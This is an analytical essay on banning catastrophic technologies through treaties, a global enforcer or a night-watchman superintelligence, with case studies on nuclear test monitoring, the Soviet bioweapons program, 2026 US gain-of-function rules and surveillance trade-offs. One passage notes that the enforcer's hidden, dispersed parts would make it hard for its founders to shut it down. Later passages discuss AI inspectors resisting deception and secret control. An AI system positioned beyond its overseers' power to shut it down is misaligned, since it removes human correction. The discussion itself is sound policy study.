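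If Neyman's night watchman could reliably prevent nuclear attacks as well as invasions, it could allow missile defense and submarine sensors. These technologies can make a first strike safer for the attacker, but no government would be able to carry one out.

An enforcer that waited for an attack to begin might be too late to stop it, so it would have to limit stockpiles in advance. An invasion takes weeks to prepare, but an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and a drone swarm already inside a city could carry out an attack in minutes.

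A second reason to restrict drones is that preventing wars between countries would not protect people whose own government attacks them with a swarm. Neyman leaves ordinary crime to national police, who might be operating the drones themselves. A limit on very large stockpiles of autonomous weapons that target people would cover this case, while letting farmers, couriers and rescue services use drones and armies keep some for defense. A general ban on small drones would block those civilian uses and be much harder to enforce, because the parts are nearly the same as those in phones and toys.

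A treaty body could not promise to stop a war, so it would need limits on first-strike technologies more than a global enforcer would, but it would have less power to impose them. In that case, agreements between particular rivals, like the 1972 treaty, are probably more realistic than a permanent worldwide ban.

The enforcer could also become a target. If one country could disable the enforcer's computers, sensors and weapons in a single strike, every other prohibition would fail too. The enforcer would therefore need something like a second-strike force, with enough separate and hidden parts that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. Those same parts would also make it harder for the enforcer's founders to shut it down.

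## What each prohibition should forbid, exempt and leave open to review

The drafters of a ban have to decide exactly which acts to forbid. For example, they could outlaw releasing an engineered pathogen, making one, or selling the machines that help to make one. A ban on release alone would inconvenience almost no honest people, but it would come too late to stop an attacker who does not fear punishment.

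### Which step to forbid

| What the rule forbids | Example | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons in war | All preparation | Almost nobody |
| A finished weapon or organism | Free-living replicators | Everything before the last step | Almost nobody, if it has no peaceful use |
| A precursor | Weapons-grade uranium | Methods that do not need it | Legitimate users of the material |
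| Equipment | Compact enrichment plants | Home-made or modified machines | Buyers, through delays and higher prices |
| A line of research | Making pathogens more contagious | Secret work and accidental discoveries | Scientists, and patients who miss out on new medicines |
| Spreading knowledge | Publishing a dangerous design | Independent rediscovery | Everyone who relies on open science |

A rule that applies at an earlier stage of preparation generally gives the enforcer more warning but restricts more people who mean no harm. Bostrom asks how long preparations for mass destruction take, how easily others can observe them, and whether observers can tell them apart from behavior worth allowing. Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes a large plant and has few other purposes, so controls on the material can work. Someone with an unrestricted molecular factory could make a weapon in private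 within hours, so a ban on the weapon alone would give no warning.

Controls on materials and equipment fail when the ingredients are already widely available, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom considers censorship a temporary measure at best.

### Purposes, lists and quantities

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of germs. A government may not make or keep a biological agent or toxin unless both the kind and the amount make sense for medicine, protection or some other peaceful use. This wording predates working genetic engineering, but the member states agree that it covers engineered organisms.

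A purpose test is weak because the same vial can be legal or illegal depending on why somebody has it. Between 1997 and 2000 the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how to defend against it, and American officials disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. A purpose test would also allow a scientist to make mirror bacteria out of curiosity, because that purpose is peaceful, even though an escape from the laboratory could do as much harm as an attack.

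The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar purpose test and adds three schedules, or lists, of chemicals. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and companies use them to work out what to report. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for permitted purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also an industrial raw material. A plant has to declare its phosgene production only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

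Lists are slow to change, however. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, but the member states did not add Novichoks to the schedules until November 2019. The attack was illegal anyway, because the purpose test covers every toxic chemical, including unscheduled ones such as chlorine.

Nuclear agreements depend more on measurable things. India described its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, as peaceful, and the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, avoids disputes about purpose by banning every nuclear explosion.

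*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends similar precision for a ban on artificial general intelligence. It argues that a rule against "whatever could cause extinction" is useless because nobody can apply it until the harm has happened, and that companies would go as far as a vague rule let them, as multinationals do with tax law. The post therefore favors strict liability for measurable precursors, meaning penalties for crossing the line even without bad intent. Its models are the IAEA's "significant quantities" of plutonium and uranium (roughly enough for one bomb) and a limit on missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

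Those numbers support the argument less well than they seem to. The significant quantities are targets for detecting losses, not limits on what anyone may own, and the missile figures come from an export arrangement among supplier countries. People could also evade a sharp limit by staying just below it. Five groups, for example, could each hold a fifth of what a bomb needs. Quantity limits make sense only when more material means more harm, as with plutonium or a stockpile of drones. They would not work for a contagious pathogen, because it multiplies and no quantity of it is safe.

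The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model for engineered organisms. It combines a general prohibition, which covers even chemicals nobody thought to list, with lists for routine checks. But its general prohibition depends on what a chemical is intended for, while the one for organisms should depend on what an organism could do, because its maker's good intentions would not prevent an accident.

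### The American policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) takes this approach without the lists. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules centered on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one centers on the consequences of the research. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

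- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of agricultural trade, both far less severe than Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. Such a low threshold may be acceptable when the penalty is the loss of a grant, but a global enforcer using the same definition would have to police much of microbiology.

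Mirror life appears only in a footnote, which counts creating mirror organisms as making an agent more harmful. Research on mirror drugs remains eligible for funding. Work on mirror ribosomes and other steps toward a living mirror cell is also eligible, unless the researchers are trying to make a mirror organism or run a substantial risk of making one.

A footnote weakens the policy's exemption for medicine. The opening section exempts essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons. But the footnote, which is attached to the definition, requires weighing a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm, and gives no rule for doing so. A vaccine developer with a borderline project could not tell from the text whether the project was exempt.

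Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes go to a new independent board, which should advise the funding agency within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases. Researchers whose work unexpectedly produces one of these outcomes must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize and report such a result can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

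The prohibition applies only to work that the federal government pays for. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report privately funded work of this kind each year, but other laboratories are only encouraged to adopt similar checks. Stopping all such research would take a new law. GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would have denied federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work.

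The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts computer-based work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The White House will instead convene a group of officials to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A global enforcer would have to cover private laboratories, because a pathogen is equally dangerous regardless of who funded it.

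### Complaints about the wording

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said the ways of implementing the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). He had given the previous policy an A minus, partly because it was clearer and more specific than the guidance before it (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024). Several experts had also called the presidential order behind the new policy vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

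Gigi Gronvall, who thought it too early to ban mirror life, believes the aim of the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research is to discourage infectious-disease research in general. She adds that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Her point also applies to strict liability, because a virologist may learn that a virus has become more dangerous only after the experiment, whereas a company can weigh its plutonium.

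Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than risk blocking research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. He made this argument in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The critics' best evidence is that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. A strain that resisted treatment could do great harm, so some of the suspensions may be justified. But NIH also suspended some antibody projects that use no pathogen, which suggests that officials won't interpret broad wording narrowly.

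The government replies that the old rules were the subjective ones. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear standard. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls it the first explicit prohibition on such research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to judge their own projects. The independent board is an improvement, since an agency that wants to fund a project has a motive to find it safe. The board does not make the definition clearer, though its published decisions might do so over time.

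The policy set an October deadline for creating the board, and CIDRAP expected implementation in mid-November. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Work that NIH had already flagged will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed new biosafety rules that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. In October, the agency revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the restriction conflicts with the network's mission (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026).

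### What a published list gives away

The more exactly a prohibition describes a dangerous organism, the more it can help an attacker looking for one. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. A journalist later recovered the memo from a computer in Kabul.

Secrecy creates other problems. Bostrom points out that a government unable to explain a ban would face enormous legal and political challenges, and that an opponent might publish the secret to show that the ban was pointless. Something similar happened in 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The case made the article famous, and the government dropped it after a newspaper printed similar information.

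One compromise is a public rule with a secret annex. The rule would describe the forbidden outcomes in general terms, and the annex would name particular agents or genetic sequences. Its safety depends on how many people can read it. If each of n readers has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − 0.999^n

If each reader of a secret annex independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5 percent with 50 readers and 63 percent with 1,000. Even with only 50 readers, the chance of a leak over a decade is 39 percent. A secret annex also leaves honest scientists unsure whether their work is legal, so they would need a way to ask before they start.

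Another option is to let people use the list without reading it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to develop, compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted database of hazards, so the supplier never sees the database and the people who run it never see the order. Someone could still learn about the list by submitting many sequences and noting which ones are refused, so the system has to identify its users and limit their attempts. Bostrom suggests licensing the service instead of the information, so that a few closely monitored companies would make DNA for everyone and other people could not simply buy their own machines.

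How much to hide depends on what is already public. A published 300-page report describes the danger of mirror bacteria, so it can no longer be kept secret. The seven outcomes in the American policy are too general to reveal much. Secrecy is most useful for specific sequences and for the reasons one design would be worse than another.

### How long a prohibition should last

Ideally a ban would last only as long as the vulnerability it guards against. In Bostrom's account, the vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable or people lose the technology that the dangerous method requires. But it may be hard to tell when that has happened.

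If a ban were permanent, the enforcer would not have to recognize when to end it, and nobody would have a reason to stockpile materials for that day or lobby to bring it forward. But a permanent ban would also preserve any mistake its drafters made. Governments have sometimes started with a trial period instead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

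A ban could instead end once a specified defense exists. Companies that wanted to use the technology would then have a reason to fund the defense, but also to press for early approval. The condition therefore has to be measurable by outsiders, such as the near disappearance of ordinary respiratory infections. The defense would also have to keep working after the ban ended.

Periodic review is more flexible. The White House must review the American policy at least every four years, and the policy replaced documents from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. That pace may suit a funding rule, but each review of a ban on a catastrophic technology could lift the ban by mistake. If the chance of that were 1 percent per review, reviews every four years would give a 22 percent chance of at least one such mistake in a century, compared with about 4 percent for reviews every 25 years.

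Reviewers may also fail to agree. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set 1999 as the date for destroying the last declared stocks of smallpox virus, and it has repeatedly postponed the decision since. The rules should therefore state what happens in a deadlock, and should keep the ban in place if lifting it would be irreversible.

A rough comparison shows when caution becomes too expensive. Keeping the ban until the next review makes sense if

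doubt × expected deaths if the defense fails > yearly deaths from the ban × years until the review

where doubt is the chance that the defense does not work. Suppose a ban on enhanced pandemic agents blocks research that would save 1,000 lives a year, and the next review is ten years away. Waiting costs 10,000 lives. If lifting the ban without a working defense carries a 1 percent chance of 1.2 billion deaths, the expected toll is 12 million. Reviewers should then lift the ban only if their doubt is below about one in 1,200.

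The answer is very different for a total ban on atomically precise manufacturing. If the technology could prevent 1 percent of the world's deaths, waiting ten years would mean about 6 million preventable deaths. If the expected toll from a failed defense were again 12 million, reviewers should lift the ban as soon as they thought the defense more likely than not to work. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison assumes the next review will settle whether the defense works. If it won't, waiting is less valuable.

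Temporary restrictions have ended well in the past. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some genetic engineering experiments. The NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience reduced early fears. Scientists could gain that experience gradually, by working with weakened bacteria in contained laboratories. To gain similar experience with mirror bacteria, they would first have to create the organism the ban is meant to prevent.

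Unlike existing prohibitions, new ones should expire by default. If a technology capable of destroying civilization appeared with only days of warning, a small expert body could ban it immediately, but the ban would lapse after perhaps two years unless the major powers confirmed it.

### A sample entry

Mirror organisms are one of the easier cases to draft, because nobody has any and they have few plausible uses. An entry might read:

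- No person or government may make, keep or release a cell that can grow and divide and consists wholly or mainly of mirror-image molecules.
- Nobody may make a working mirror ribosome, or a mirror genome longer than the limit in a confidential annex, without a license.
- Other mirror molecules, including drugs, need no license, and neither does work on ordinary synthetic cells.
- The ban on living mirror cells has no exemption for defensive research, for governments or for the enforcer.
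- Anyone may ask the licensing office whether planned work needs a license. The office must answer within 30 days, and nobody who follows its answer commits an offense.
- An independent panel reviews the licensing rules every five years and the ban on living mirror cells every 25 years. The ban continues unless two reviews in a row find that a tested defense would protect people, crops and wild ecosystems.

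The word "mainly" is a weak point, because someone could build a cell that was slightly less than half mirror-image and claim it was legal. The rule also forbids a mirror cell that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Such a cell might be a fairly safe way to make drugs, but an exemption for it would let people build a cell one modification away from being able to live in the wild.

Two laboratories could also evade the length limit on genomes by each making half of one and joining the halves later, so the licensing office would have to look for projects whose products could be combined. If the annex leaked, people would know how much they could make without attracting attention.

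Refusing an exemption for defense has a serious drawback. If a secret program released mirror bacteria, nobody would have tested treatments on the real organism. But defensive research under an exemption would create the organism, and governments can stretch exemptions. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows some chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died. It took the convention's members until 2021 to decide that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

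The condition for ending the ban on living mirror cells may be impossible to meet, because nobody can fully test a defense against mirror bacteria without making some. The ban would be permanent in practice unless simulations or experiments on mirror molecules became convincing enough to replace that test, and its drafters should say so when they propose it.

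## Detecting violations, and what the monitoring costs

A ban removes a danger only if the enforcer can detect violations in time to stop them. The difficulty of detection depends mostly on what a violator needs. A country that enriches uranium has to run a plant and obtain tonnes of ore, while someone who engineers a virus may need only a room that looks like thousands of others. The table ranks the candidate technologies roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

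| Candidate | What a violator needs | What an enforcer can look for | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State nuclear arsenals | Warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers | Launchers and nuclear tests | A few hidden warheads |
| Fissile material | An enrichment plant or reactor, and tonnes of uranium | Mines, plants and missing material | A compact, undeclared plant |
| Very large drone forces | Factories and billions of parts | Bulk purchases of motors, batteries and explosives | Civilian drones that an army could convert |
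| Mirror bacteria | Specialists, mirror molecules and at least $500 million | Suppliers of mirror molecules | A secret state program |
| Dirty bombs | Radioactive material from a hospital or factory | Thefts and stray radiation | A well-shielded source |
| Engineered pathogens | A small laboratory and synthetic DNA | DNA orders and laboratory staff | A team that makes its own DNA |
| Free-living replicators | An unrestricted molecular factory, which nobody has yet | The factories | A garage, once such factories are common |

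This order will change as ingredients and equipment get cheaper.

### The record on nuclear tests

Nuclear explosions are the easiest violation to detect, because they shake the ground and often release radioactive gas that the wind carries abroad. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for them with seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and air samplers that check for radioactivity. It has 307 of its 337 planned facilities running.

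North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was a hard case for the network, which was then only 60 percent operational. US intelligence put the explosion at less than a kiloton, according to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*, while most countries' first tests were between 9 and 60 kilotons. More than 20 seismic stations still recorded it, and governments had a first automatic analysis in less than two hours, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Nuclear Test*. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, 7,500 km away, found traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, though that count would leave out any undeclared test that went undetected.

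Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, puts the detection limit of the CTBTO's monitoring network at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The event was below that limit, with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small tremors at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said they were too weak to establish their cause from these data alone. China denied the accusation, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) pointed to Floyd's earlier finding that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

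Inspectors at the site might have determined whether the alleged test took place, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and nine more countries must ratify it first. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research center in Vienna, notes that checking is even harder now that years have passed.

Monitoring for nuclear tests is cheap. *The Organization* puts the CTBTO's 2026 budget at $139.31 million, less than two cents for each person on Earth. But the network cannot find a weapon that its owner never tests, and the United States bombed Hiroshima with a design it had not tested. Finding untested weapons takes inspectors, and governments can refuse to let them in. In June, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February.

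### The Soviet biological weapons program

Biological weapons are much easier to hide, because the work looks like ordinary medical or agricultural research. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it from the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program, which grew to 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

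Part of the Soviet biological weapons program operated inside Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian organization. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the program was even more secret than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from defectors and former staff.

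An accident nearly exposed the program in 1979. Workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. At least 68 people died, and the government blamed tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks in satellite images and intercepted signals. They concluded that the plant was responsible, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted this and in 1988 called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". He changed his mind only after leading a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims whose locations the team could map had been downwind of the plant.

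The full program came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) cites Kremlin documents showing that officials then continued the cover-up and misled even their own president. In August 1990 the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before, but officials kept denying the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed.

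The lack of inspections also meant that an honest government could not prove its innocence. The United States had ended its biological weapons program, but Zilinskas thinks the Soviet general in charge of biological warfare probably told his colleagues that the Americans had secretly moved it to private companies and universities.

An enforcer could demand entry to any building, which Western governments could not do in the 1980s, but it would still have to know which buildings to enter. Informants would be much less help against a small group than they were against the Soviet Union. If 10,000 people knew enough to expose the Soviet program, and one of them did so in the 17 years after the convention was signed, then each person had about a 1 in 170,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. At the same rate, a team of five would keep its secret for 34,000 years on average. Members of a cult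 might be more willing to talk than Soviet scientists, who faced severe punishment, but the enforcer could not count on it.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's example of the real-time surveillance that Type-1 dangers might require is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI systems classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer over an audio link, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

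Bostrom calculated in 2019 that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost $140 per person a year. At that price, monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. That is about 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, where GDP is roughly $115 trillion. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP is roughly $210 trillion and the share is 0.55 percent. In 2019 the shares were about 1.2 and 0.8 percent, so his claim was correct only at purchasing-power parity.

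Market rates are a better guide than purchasing power for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere, but not for the officers' wages. Countries also differ widely from the average. In a country where income is $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 percent of that income, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate. If it is right, universal surveillance would cost about 8,000 times as much as the CTBTO but less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces. Bostrom thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Cost alone would probably not stop frightened governments from building the system.

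### False alarms

A more serious problem is that plotters are extremely rare. If one person in a million is planning mass destruction, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 plotters. Suppose a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would then produce about 8 million false alarms, and

share of alarms that are real = 8,000 / (8,000 + 8,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

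An alarm from a detector that is right about 99.9 percent of innocent people would therefore be wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities in his "easy nukes" scenario, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Using this detector would mean jailing a thousand. Reducing that to a hundred would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and 800,000 innocent people would still go to prison. Bostrom also mentions milder measures, such as making only people on a watch list wear the tags, or barring people under weak suspicion from buying dangerous equipment.

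The total of 8 million assumes that the detector judges each person once, but the tags would judge people continuously. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people every day, the average person would set off a false alarm about once every three years. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day, which a world government could afford. These errors might be tolerable if each led to a brief question, but not if each led to an arrest.

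Further checks would clear most of the innocent people. If each check cleared 99 percent of them, one check would reduce 8 million false alarms to 80,000, and a second would reduce them to 800. But if each check also wrongly cleared 1 percent of the plotters, about 160 of the 8,000 would escape. Missing so few would be a great success if the plotters were building city-destroying bombs, but probably a failure if they were making a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release. The checks would also tend to make the same mistakes. For example, every check might flag a vaccine researcher who handles dangerous viruses at night.

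### Watching chokepoints instead of people

Monitoring fewer people would make the number of false alarms manageable. Righetti estimated that nearly a million people could engineer a known virus if AI taught them laboratory skills. The same detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. But if plotters were no more common in this group than elsewhere, the group would contain only one, so there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each plotter.

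That ratio improves only if the enforcer watches for something more revealing than general behavior. An order for the DNA of a pandemic virus has few innocent explanations, and neither does a loss of plutonium from a nuclear plant. Checking DNA orders and nuclear material also leaves most people's private lives alone, since most people never buy DNA or nuclear material.

Bostrom suggests starting with measures of this kind in biology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, vet staff and customers, and make it easier for whistleblowers to report concerns. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, a practice that became more important after the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the present system. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for the country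 with the laxest ones, and the rules focus on samples of microbes although information and technology are increasingly the greater danger. A global enforcer could correct both weaknesses, but if new technology removed a chokepoint, the enforcer could no longer monitor it.

### AI inspectors

AI might make close monitoring less intrusive. Companies and governments resist inspections partly because a human inspector in a drug company or a military laboratory may learn secrets unrelated to the ban. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only violations and delete the rest. Arms-control researchers have built simple devices that work on this principle. They measure the radiation from a warhead and show only a green or red light, so the inspector learns whether the object passes the test but not how it works.

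Bostrom proposes a similar principle for surveillance of people, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to permit the system to operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information needed for the decision. In one version, the system would send an anonymous recording of suspicious behavior to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten voted to investigate.

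In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests dividing the enforcer into several AI systems, with one deciding what to do, another checking that the action is within the enforcer's powers, and another carrying it out. A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI might be better than people at using surveillance only for its intended purpose. This would be a major advantage, since human agencies often find new uses for information they already have.

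AI inspectors would still raise false alarms, but they could investigate most alarms before any person saw the recording. They would have to resist deception by the people they inspect, who could hide equipment or tamper with the sensors. The hardest requirement is for every major power to be confident that nobody has built in a secret way to control the inspectors. Anyone able to change the definition of a violation could use a system designed to detect pathogens to find protesters instead.

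### Powers that outlast their purpose

The main objection to strong enforcement is that a power meant for a short list of dangers could serve anyone who gained control of it. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez warned that even if the authorities respected the law for many years, the system would be "difficult to dismantle, and prove too potent a tool of control" if people willing to misuse it came to power.

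Bostrom himself gives several versions of the objection. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become more cautious and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because a bad one might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better alternative. In a footnote he considers rulers who could gain by killing much of their population. Today such rulers would risk a revolt and economic collapse, but AI police and robot workers might remove both restraints. He thinks the same technology would usually weaken their motive too, since they could stay in power without killing anyone and would be rich enough to support everybody.

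One reply is to build the system but leave it mostly switched off until a danger appears. Bostrom takes this option seriously because a full surveillance system would take many years to build, while there might be only days of warning before a black ball. However, a system on standby is what Sanchez feared. Legal and technical safeguards would help, but Bostrom admits that they might have design flaws, and that even a well-run system might lead others to copy it without the same protections.

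His strongest reply is that if a catastrophe would lead governments to build mass surveillance anyway, a careful system built in a calm period might be less dangerous than a hasty one built in a crisis. This is plausible, but it assumes that the careful system would prevent the hasty one, and a frightened government might instead remove the safeguards from the system it already had. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. If he is right, the people in charge might also misjudge when to switch the system on.

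Neyman proposes giving the enforcer few duties, including preventing permanent, AI-enforced authoritarianism. He concedes that badly chosen rules could lock in a bad arrangement. Only a consensus of the major powers could change the enforcer's duties, which would keep a later dictator from redirecting it but would also make badly chosen rules very hard to correct.

### Comparing the two dangers

A rough test of whether monitoring is worth its political risk is

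cut in yearly chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > added yearly chance of lasting tyranny × harm of tyranny

Suppose that a lasting worldwide tyranny would be about as bad as the devastation of civilization, and that universal surveillance adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a tyranny. To do more good than harm, surveillance would have to cut the yearly chance of devastation by more than that. Effective surveillance would easily do so in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario, but almost certainly not for engineered versions of known viruses, which fall far short of his threshold for devastation.

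Nobody knows the chance of tyranny, but it depends heavily on what information the enforcer collects. Seismometers cannot identify dissidents, and records of uranium shipments are only slightly more useful for that. Records of DNA orders reveal some scientific and commercial secrets, and cameras worn by everyone would reveal nearly everything. Monitoring nuclear tests and materials is therefore easy to justify even if it prevents only a small risk, while universal surveillance requires strong evidence of a danger that no narrower measure can stop.

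### Whether minimal surveillance would be enough

Neyman's night watchman would avoid most of this dilemma if it needed only "minimally intrusive surveillance", as he proposes. He guesses that this would be enough to stop bioterrorism, but gives no evidence. He could be right if a superintelligence could recognize a plot from DNA orders, equipment sales and shipping records, without cameras in homes. The record so far is discouraging, although the defenders had no superintelligence to help them. The Soviet program survived for years despite satellites and spies, and nearly all the DNA suppliers that Esvelt's team tested failed to stop the team's orders.

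Exercises could test the guess. Authorized teams would secretly try to complete harmless imitations of a forbidden project, using any method they could think of, while the monitoring system received only the limited data Neyman has in mind. The organizers would count the projects it missed and the honest laboratories it wrongly flagged.

Measuring the miss rate reliably would take many trials. If the system caught all n independent test projects, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 successes, it might still miss 1 percent of plots. With two real attempts a year, one would then go undetected about every 50 years, which is far too often for a pathogen that could kill billions. The tests would also have to continue for as long as the ban did, because cheaper laboratory equipment could give plotters ways to avoid the records that the system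 relies on.
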